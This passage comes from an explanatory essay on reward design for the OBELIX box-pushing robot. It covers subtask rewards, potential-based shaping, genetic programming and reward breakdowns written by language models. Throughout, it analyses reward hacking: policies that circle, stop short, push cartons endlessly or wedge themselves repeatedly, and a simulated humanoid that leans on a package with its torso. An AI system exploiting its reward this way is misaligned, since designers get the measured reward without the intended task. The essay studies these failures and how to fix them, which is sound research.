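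OBELIX would have had trouble learning this exact loop. The front NEAR bits read the same at 17, 14 and 11 inches, but in the loop the robot must drive forward at the first two distances and turn at the third. A smooth wall at 45 degrees might also deflect the sonar pulse, so the sensor would detect nothing. Still, the example shows that an average reward of 0.16 is not by itself evidence that a robot can find boxes.

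### Circling in a clearing

In a clearing surrounded by obstacles, the robot can follow a better loop with only two rules. Suppose the obstacles form a rough ring a little over four feet across, and the robot starts near the middle with an obstacle 20 inches ahead. It drives forward 3 inches, which switches on the NEAR bits and earns a reward of 3. Then it turns 45 degrees, which earns a reward of −1 and leaves it facing another part of the ring 20 inches away. After doing this eight times, it is back where it started.

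The finder's reward averages 1 per step under both versions of the reward, because every forward move switches the bits from off to on. Its rules are simple enough for OBELIX's sensors. The robot goes forward if the front FAR bits are on and turns if the front NEAR bits are on.

With γ at 0.9, circling forever is worth

(3 − 0.9 × 1)/(1 − 0.9²) = 2.1/0.19 ≈ 11.1

The robot could instead drive straight up to a carton from the same starting point. The six steps this takes are worth 6.2 if the bits only have to be on and 1.0 if they have to switch on. The pusher then takes over, and the finder's table still holds the starting value of 0 for the state the robot has reached. Circling therefore earns more under both versions of the reward. Even if the ring consisted entirely of cartons, a finder that maximised its reward would circle inside it without touching one.

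OBELIX probably did not spend much time doing this. A finder that did would have averaged well above 0.16, and one random action in ten would soon have knocked the robot off its circle. The behaviour would have been more likely in a longer run in a tidier room, with less random movement.

### Stopping short of the carton

The gap between the NEAR and BUMP ranges creates a simpler problem. A robot 11 inches from a carton needs three more forward moves to touch it. All three end with the NEAR bits off, so the finder receives a total discounted penalty of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. If the robot turns back and forth by 22 degrees instead, the carton stays in view of the front sonars and every step earns 0, so the finder does better by staying in front of the carton than by reaching it.

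OBELIX's coarse sensors probably kept it from earning its reward while failing the task. It could not distinguish 11 inches from 14 or 17, so it had to use one rule for all three distances. If the bits only have to be on, going forward earns 3 from two of those distances and −1 from the third, so it is a good choice on average. The robot then drives past the point where its reward favoured stopping. If Mahadevan and Connell had used the sonars' quarter-inch readings, the finder could have learned to stop at 11 inches.

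If the bits have to switch on, even coarse sensors do little to prevent a behaviour from earning its reward while failing the task, because going forward from the three distances earns 0, 0 and −1, which is never more than the 0 for turning. OBELIX did go on to push cartons, which is weak evidence for the other version.

### When another behaviour takes over

The ranking of the behaviours prevents some of these failures. For example, the finder cannot earn points by leaning on a wall, because it loses control of the robot on contact. But zigzagging, circling and stopping short all avoid contact, so neither of the other behaviours ever takes over.

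A behaviour is not penalised for losing control. A finder on a large empty floor keeps losing points until the pusher takes over, so it can gain by bumping into any object.

The pusher could push walls, as Asterix did. A head-on push soon makes the wheels strain, so the unwedger would take over after the pusher had earned a point or two. The outcome is less certain at an angle, because BUMP stays on even if the robot is heading 45 degrees away from square-on. If the robot skidded along the wall without drawing enough current to turn on STUCK, the pusher would earn 1 for every forward step and nothing would interrupt it.

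The pusher's reward also conflicts with the final part of its job, which is to push the carton until it jams, because jamming ends the pusher's control of the robot. Ten pushes to the wall earn 6.5 in discounted reward. If the robot can instead steer the carton around the middle of the room forever, repeating four pushes and a turn that keeps contact, it earns 8.4. Counting pushing steps would not reveal the problem, because a robot that pushes a carton in circles also scores very well on that measure. Whether this counts as failure depends on what the carton was for, though in a warehouse it clearly would.

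No other behaviour can interrupt the unwedger before its five-step timer runs out, which gives the robot just enough time to free itself and get stuck again. The robot turns 45 degrees, which ends the stall, then turns another 45 and drives forward along the wall, earning the unwedger 1 point. Then it makes two turns back and drives into the wall, stalling again as the timer expires. Mahadevan and Connell wrote that the unwedger loses 3 points if the robot "continues to be stalled". The loop would lose points if the program also applied this penalty to a new stall, but if it penalised only a continuing one, the unwedger could earn a point every six steps by repeatedly getting the robot stuck.

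### A good finder and a good pusher can make a poor team

Even if every loophole were closed, a problem would remain when one behaviour hands over to another. The finder is rewarded for reaching an object regardless of the angle at which the robot meets it, but that angle largely determines how well the pusher can do.

Suppose the robot can reach a carton in six steps by driving straight ahead, but will meet it near one edge. With two extra turns, it would meet the carton in the middle. It would make the turns first, while the NEAR bits are off, and the finder would lose 1 for each. The pusher can make at most two pushes from the edge before the carton slips away for good, but it can make ten from the middle.

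| | Straight approach | Centred approach |
|---|---|---|
| Steps under the finder | 6 | 8 |
| Finder's discounted reward | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Good pushes | 2 | 10 |
| Pusher's discounted reward | −0.5 | 6.5 |
| Share of all steps spent pushing | 22% | 56% |

The finder learns the straight approach because it earns a reward of 6.2 rather than 3.1. This leaves the pusher in a bad starting position, from which it does as well as possible. Each behaviour maximises its own reward, but the robot pushes the carton only one-fifth as far as it could have.

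Thomas Dietterich calls this kind of result recursive optimality. A controller is recursively optimal if each part has the best policy for its own subtask, given what the parts below it do, without regard to what happens after the subtask ends. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same division into parts would do better on the whole task.

For example, a robot in a two-room maze has to leave the left-hand room and reach a goal in the right-hand one. If its first subtask is just to get out of the room, it learns to use the nearest door, even from places where the other door would make the whole journey shorter.

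OBELIX fits the term only loosely. In Dietterich's scheme, each part still receives the reward for the real task, and the designer adds a reward that depends on how the subtask ends. Mahadevan and Connell replaced the task reward, so even a perfect finder would be optimal only for driving up to things.

One remedy is to make each part account for how much its final state is worth to the rest of the task. In the maze, suppose the goal is two steps from one door and six from the other, and each step gives a reward of −1. Rewards of −2 and −6 for leaving by the two doors would make the robot choose correctly, but the designer has to know those numbers in advance. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, explain that designers had to either ignore the value of the final states and risk poor behaviour, or represent it explicitly, which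 can take a great deal of storage because it depends on everything that happens later. Their method builds this value from the Q functions at higher levels, and they show that in many cases it avoids both problems. In *Economic Hierarchical Q-Learning*, by Schultink, Cavallo and Parkes, a higher-level learner gives subsidies to a lower-level one so that it benefits from acting for the good of the whole.

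For OBELIX, the simplest version would use the pusher's estimates instead of the finder's to value the moment of contact. With the numbers above, the straight approach is then worth 5.87 (6.15 − 0.53 × 0.9⁶) and the centred one 5.89 (3.09 + 6.51 × 0.9⁸).

The better approach wins by so little that a slightly larger reward for finding would reverse the result. Doubling the pusher's rewards would make the margin comfortable. Fixing the handover therefore requires the designers to decide how much a push is worth compared with a find, a decision they didn't have to make under the fixed ranking.

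### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

Designers can also keep the reward for the real task and add a bonus that guides the learner towards it. By the 1999 result of Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell, the best policies stay the same if the bonus for moving from state x to state y by action a depends only on the potential Φ of the two states:

F(x, a, y) = γΦ(y) − Φ(x)

The bonus can be large for moving to a promising state, but the robot has to pay it back when it leaves.

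The proof is short. Suppose a robot passes through states x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on. Its discounted total of bonuses is

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

The γΦ(x₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(x₁) from the second, and later terms cancel in the same way. If the run never ends, only −Φ(x₀) remains. This depends only on where the robot starts, so it changes every policy's total by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged.

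We can test the finder's reward this way by treating 1 per push as the reward for the real task and the finder's 3 and −1 as the bonus. If the bonus had the required form, every endless course of action from a given state would collect the same total. In the clearing, a robot with an obstacle 20 inches ahead can circle and collect 11.1. From the same position, it can instead turn back and forth between two headings that both have nothing within 18 inches, and collect −10. No value of Φ for that state can produce both totals, so the bonus does not have the required form.

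The bonus is not potential-based, but that does not prove it would change the best policy in Mahadevan and Connell's laboratory. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, a 2022 paper that extends the 1999 result, describes all the changes to a reward that leave the best policies as they were, and potentials are only some of them. But according to the study notes *Inverse RL*, potentials are the only safe form of added bonus when the designer cannot assume anything about how actions lead from one state to the next. A designer who doesn't know how the furniture will be arranged is roughly in that position. The danger is real in the clearing, where a robot that circles forever collects 11.1 in bonuses, while one that pushes on every step forever would collect only 10 from the task itself.

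A small change removes the gain from circling. Let Φ be 3 when the front NEAR bits are on and 0 otherwise. Switching them on then earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and switching them off brings a penalty of 3. The penalty comes one step later, so its discounted value is also 2.7, which cancels the reward on each turn around the clearing.

The same potential is less useful for finding cartons, because the NEAR bits turn off at 9 inches and the robot loses the bonus before it makes contact. The *Lecture Reward Engineering* slides suggest using the negative of the distance to the goal as the potential, scaled so that the bonus does not overwhelm the real reward. OBELIX's sonars could measure distance well enough for that, but they could not distinguish cartons from other objects. The robot might still have wasted some time driving up to walls, but the bonus would not have made this the best policy.

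A potential-based bonus works only when added to a reward for the real task. If Mahadevan and Connell had given the finder only the bonus, its total reward would have been −Φ(x₀) for every policy, which would have given it no basis for choosing one action over another. The bonus therefore suits the single learner better than a separate finder.

The guarantee also concerns the policy that is best in the long run, but OBELIX had only 2,000 steps. In that time, a reward that fails the test can still help more than it hurts if the robot learns to approach objects long before it could discover that circling earns more reward.

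## How much of the design work moved into the task breakdown

Mahadevan and Connell wanted learning to spare designers from programming each behaviour by hand. In *Automatic Programming of Robots Using Genetic Programming*, Koza and Rice (1992) counted 13 decisions that Mahadevan and Connell had made before OBELIX began to learn, and judged that these had probably taken more effort than programming the robot by hand.

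### Thirteen decisions before learning began

The decisions concern three things: how to divide the task, what the robot could sense, and how much reward to give.

| Subject | Numbers in the list | Count | What the decisions cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task breakdown | 1–4, 10, 13 | 6 | Matters such as which behaviours to have, how to rank them, when each applies and how long it lingers |
| Sensing and state | 5–7, 12 | 4 | Matters such as where the sonars point, how readings become bits and how to compare two readings |
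| Reward values | 8, 9, 11 | 3 | The amounts for the finder, the pusher and the unwedger |

By this count, the task breakdown took twice as many decisions as the reward functions. The Hamming weights in the list are doubtful because Koza and Rice describe them differently from the AAAI-91 paper. Hayes gives the same weights as the AAAI-91 paper, so that paper's version is safer, though the count is the same with either version.

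Counting the design decisions gives easy and hard ones equal weight. The ranking of the behaviours is on the list, although the applicability conditions nearly determine it. The five-step timer is a single number, but a designer had to notice that the pusher needed it.

The single learner needed about five of the 13 decisions on the list, because it used the same sensors and the same ways of comparing readings, and had one reward function. Splitting the task added the other eight, six for the breakdown and two for the extra reward functions, and roughly doubled the number of pushing steps.

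Someone programming the robot by hand would also have to decide what the sensor bits mean and, if working in Connell's style, choose behaviours, conditions and a ranking. Learning added only four of the decisions: the three sets of reward values and the weights for comparing readings. It also required settings such as the learning rate, but nobody had to write the three rules for choosing actions.

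So the claim about effort depends on whether those four decisions and the settings took more work than three hand-written rules. Mahadevan and Connell wrote such rules for the programs they compared with the learners, but their AAAI-91 paper doesn't report how long either job took. The claim is most believable for the unwedger, because "Keep turning right until you can drive forward" is a very short program and OBELIX had trouble learning which way to turn.

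### Evolving a program from one measure

Koza and Rice proposed genetic programming as an alternative. This method scores a set of random programs on the task, builds the next generation by copying the better programs and swapping pieces between them, and repeats. Their simulated robot had to move a box from the middle of an irregularly shaped room to a wall, and the score was the box's final distance from the wall. They did not specify any behaviours, ranking or separate rewards.

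With a population of 500, a successful program appeared in generation 45. With a population of 2,000, one appeared in generation 20.

Scoring the box's position avoids several of the problems with OBELIX's rewards. A program gains nothing by pushing against a wall, circling in a clearing or steering the box around the middle of the room forever. It also gets partial credit for moving the box some of the way, so evolution can favour a program that is only slightly better than the rest. But the score requires knowing where the box is. A simulator tracks this automatically, whereas OBELIX's sensors could not even reliably tell a box from a wall, so a person would have had to measure the distance after every trial.

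There would have been a great many trials. Each program ran from four starting positions, for up to 350 steps each time. Counting the initial population as generation 0, the first run therefore needed at most

500 programs × 46 generations × 4 starts = 92,000 trials

or about 32 million steps. At one step per second, that would take just over a year, compared with 33 minutes for OBELIX's 2,000 steps. The larger population succeeded in fewer generations, but with the same four starts its limit would be 168,000 trials, so it did not necessarily need less computing.

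This difference in practice explains much of the difference in human work. Koza and Rice themselves attributed the amount of human knowledge in OBELIX to the computational demands of reinforcement learning. A designer with only 2,000 steps has good reason to supply anything already obvious, such as the rule that a stalled robot should stop pushing.

They also made at least eight design decisions of their own. They gave their robot different sensors from OBELIX's, with twelve sonars that covered the full circle and reported distances as numbers. In the first version, the programs also received the shortest of these distances as a ready-made input. The programs could use branches that tested whether the robot was bumped or stuck, the same two conditions that switch on OBELIX's pusher and unwedger. The other decisions were the robot's movements, the score, the length of a trial, the starting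 positions and the population size.

Almost none of these eight concern how to divide the task, and this is the strongest part of the case against OBELIX's design. Koza and Rice's results show that a simulated robot can learn to move a box without a hand-made task breakdown if it has enough practice. But they compared their results with the published account of OBELIX, and nobody ran the two methods on the same robot, so the comparison does not show that genetic programming needs less human effort than Q-learning for the same job.

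### Filling in a plan sketch

In their AAAI-91 paper, Mahadevan and Connell explicitly assume that the robot starts with the applicability conditions and the ranking, and they list learning the ranking as future work. They used OBELIX to test whether a robot could learn the rest.

Hayes's term "plan sketch" is a fair name for this arrangement. Hayes also told students that most of the effort in applying reinforcement learning to a real robot goes into setting up the problem, but that a reward function may still be easier to write than a controller. Hayes described Asterix's failures in the same lecture, so this cautious support for rewards takes them into account.

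Rodney Brooks complained in 1992 about splitting tasks into little pieces. The risk is that if a person has already found the right pieces, only the easy part may be left to learn. That was not quite the case for OBELIX, because Mahadevan and Connell left the learner the hardest part to program, which was keeping a rotating carton in front of a round robot.

### Example runs instead of a breakdown

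In *Effective Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Robots*, Smart and Kaelbling claim that a reward is easier to write than a controller, but only if the reward is sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere. They consider dense rewards, which are nonzero most of the time, much harder to construct. OBELIX's finder had a dense reward, so Mahadevan and Connell took on the harder kind of reward design when they split the task.

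Smart and Kaelbling kept a single sparse reward and gave the robot example runs instead of dividing the problem by hand, which they mention as one way earlier researchers had made learning easier. In the first phase, a person with a joystick or a simple program drove the robot while Q-learning updated its estimates from the robot's experience. In the second phase, the learned policy controlled the robot and continued to improve.

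In one task, a real robot earned a reward of 10 for reaching the end of a corridor and 0 otherwise. A person drove the robot quite sloppily with a joystick, and Q-learning used these runs as experience without trying to copy them. By the end of training, the robot's average time was statistically indistinguishable from the best one of the researchers could manage with the joystick.

The examples saved a lot of searching. Even under the most favourable setting, a simulated robot that chose its turns at random took more than two hours to reach the end of a similar corridor for the first time, whereas the real robot completed all its training in about two hours.

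Smart and Kaelbling avoided dividing the task, but they still had to do design work to simplify it. They chose three inputs: the distance to the end of the corridor, the robot's position between the walls, and the angle to a target point that moved ahead of the robot. They found this angle gave smoother driving than the angle between the robot and the corridor. A hand-written rule set the forward speed, so the robot learned only how to steer.

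Mahadevan and Connell could have tried something similar on OBELIX by having a person drive the robot up to cartons and push them while the single learner watched. The learner might then have seen hundreds of pushes instead of a few dozen. They suggested that watching a person might help their approach scale to more complex tasks, but they don't report trying it. But examples would not have given the single learner the memory it lacked.

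### Learning the breakdown

OBELIX learned its behaviours but used a fixed rule to switch between them. Maes and Brooks's walking robot had fixed behaviours and learned when to switch. *Transfer of Learning by Composing Solutions of Elemental Sequential Tasks* (Singh, 1992) combined both kinds of learning.

Singh's simulated robot moved around an 8-by-8 grid with obstacles and three marked places, A, B and C. It had three simple tasks (visit A, visit B and visit C) and three composite tasks (A then C, B then C, and A then B then C). The robot received a reward of −0.05 for each move and 1 for completing a task. It received no reward for completing the first part of a composite task, and the command that identified each task did not indicate its parts.

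The controller had three Q-learners and a gating module that chose which one to use at each step. All three learners started with random estimates and no assigned job. After each step, the program measured how well each learner had predicted the result and made the largest correction to the one with the smallest error, so a learner that was slightly better at one job became better still. The gating module learned to choose whichever learner predicted best for the current part of the task.

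The learners can share their knowledge because of a simple relationship between the values of simple and composite tasks. Under Singh's assumptions, which include no discounting,

Q(composite task, x, a) = Q(current part, x, a) + K

where K depends on the composite task and the part the robot has reached, but not on the state x or the action a.

Suppose A is five moves away and C is eight moves beyond A. Visiting A alone is worth 1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75, and visiting A and then C is worth 1 − 13 × 0.05 = 0.35. If the robot starts only three moves from A, the values are 0.85 and 0.45. Adding C changes the value by −0.40 in both cases. A robot that has already learned to reach A can therefore reuse all its Q values for the first part of the composite task and has to learn only one new number.

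Singh compared this controller with one that had a separate learner for each of the six tasks. The separate learners did better at first, but they took much longer to learn the composite tasks. After 10,000 trials, Singh's gating module divided the tasks correctly. In one example of "A then C", the module used one learner for the first seven moves and then switched to another.

In another experiment, a single learner practised visiting C for 1,000 trials. Singh then stopped it from changing, added a second learner and set the task "B then C". The second learner discovered how to reach B, although the robot had never practised reaching B as a separate task and was rewarded only at C. When Singh let the first learner keep changing, it partly forgot how to reach C and the whole process took longer.

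The designer still had to provide a good deal of the task breakdown. In the main experiment, there were as many learners as marked places, and the controller received three extra bits recording whether the robot had already reached A, B and C. Reaching one of these places is exactly where one part of a task ends and the next begins, so the designer had already chosen where the tasks would be divided. The controller had to discover which parts each command required and in what order.

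OBELIX would also break one of Singh's assumptions. In his grid, each part of a task ends in a single place, so the value of what follows doesn't depend on the robot's route. In OBELIX, the reward the pusher can expect depends on the angle at which the finder reaches the box, so no single K could cover every case. Sharing learners between tasks would also have helped less, since OBELIX had only one task to learn. Even in Singh's experiments, separate learners were faster when the robot had only the three simple tasks, because training the gating module to choose between learners took time.

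### Breakdowns written by language models

Since 2025, several research groups have used language models to divide the task. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes close to automating everything that Mahadevan and Connell wrote by hand. In a single reply, GPT-4o wrote a list of subtasks, a test for which subtask currently applied, and a measure of progress on each. On two of the hardest simulated robot-arm tasks, the resulting controllers succeeded almost every time, while the comparison methods succeeded less than 15% of the time.

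The program rewarded changes in progress, using the potential-based form described earlier. When Zhang and colleagues used the progress measure itself as the reward, success first rose and then fell, even as the reward kept rising. A robot rewarded for being nearly finished can keep collecting reward by staying nearly finished, much as OBELIX's finder could gain by stopping short of a carton. A task breakdown written by a model can therefore have the same kind of loophole as one written by a person.

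Dividing the task often helps a great deal, but not always. In *CRAFT* (Choi, Ryu and colleagues, 2025), a language model wrote a series of training stages for pairs of simulated robots, with a reward for each stage. The table compares this with training on the final reward alone, and with Eureka, an earlier system in which a model repeatedly rewrites one reward for the whole task. Each figure is the average success rate of the best three of five attempts.

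| Task | Final reward only | Eureka | Staged training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two four-legged robots pass through a gate | 15% | 83% | 78% |
| One robot balances a seesaw while another climbs it | 25% | 15% | 59% |
| Two arms lift a pot and keep it level | 8% | 41% | 95% |

At the gate, a better single reward worked about as well as stages. The controller trained in stages succeeded in 13 of 20 runs on real robots, without further training. But Choi and colleagues gave the model an example reward and helper functions, including one that calculated the pot's tilt. That is the same kind of work as choosing what OBELIX's NEAR and BUMP bits should mean.

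*Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) includes a task much like OBELIX's, in which a simulated humanoid had to walk up to a package and push it to a target. GPT-5 divided the instruction into seven subtasks and wrote a reward for each. The robot soon delivered the package every time, but by leaning on it with its torso. After processing videos of these deliveries, GPT-5 changed the reward so that pushing counted only when both hands were on the package. Another model's rating of how well the robot followed the instruction rose from 0.30 to 0.68 out of 1.

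The video reviews improved the results more than the task breakdown did. In tests on this task and one that involved plugging in a charger, adding the reviews raised average success from 55% to 83% and the rating from 0.35 to 0.82. Adding subtasks then raised success to 100%, but the rating only to 0.84. Hayes's advice to watch the robot do the real task applies to automated designers too.

Lee and colleagues' system adds the rewards for all the subtasks together and trains one learner on the total. In a basketball task, the rewards for catching the ball discouraged the robot from trying to throw it. OBELIX avoided this problem by keeping its rewards separate.

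Just telling the learner which subtask it is on may help. *ARM-FM* (Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to write "reward machines", which track the stage a task has reached and give a reward for each advance. Human correction was optional. On three long puzzles with keys and doors, the learner using these machines came close to the maximum reward, while the other learners made no progress.

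They also separated two benefits that the OBELIX experiment had mixed together. When one learner had to handle up to ten tasks at once, it did well only when it had both the extra rewards and information about the current stage. This supports the idea that OBELIX's timers, which gave it a little memory, mattered alongside its more frequent rewards, though the tasks were very different.

On real robots, much of the remaining human work is in preparing the surroundings. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents improve robot controllers by running experiments on physical robot arms. The agents first built safety limits, an automatic success check and a way to reset the scene. People assessed and corrected the results, and supplied a few minutes of successful and failed examples for the success check. The agents then worked without human help and reached 99% success,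 with up to eight tries per run, on several tasks, including pushing a T-shaped block into place.

For tasks that depended on careful contact, the reset put the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as just before it inserts a pin. This is a practical version of the reset operator in Lin's analysis, which OBELIX lacked, and it moves part of the task breakdown into the reset. Real surfaces were still difficult. When the agents wrote control rules for the block-pushing task without training a neural network, all three agents tested succeeded in simulation, but only one succeeded on the real robot.
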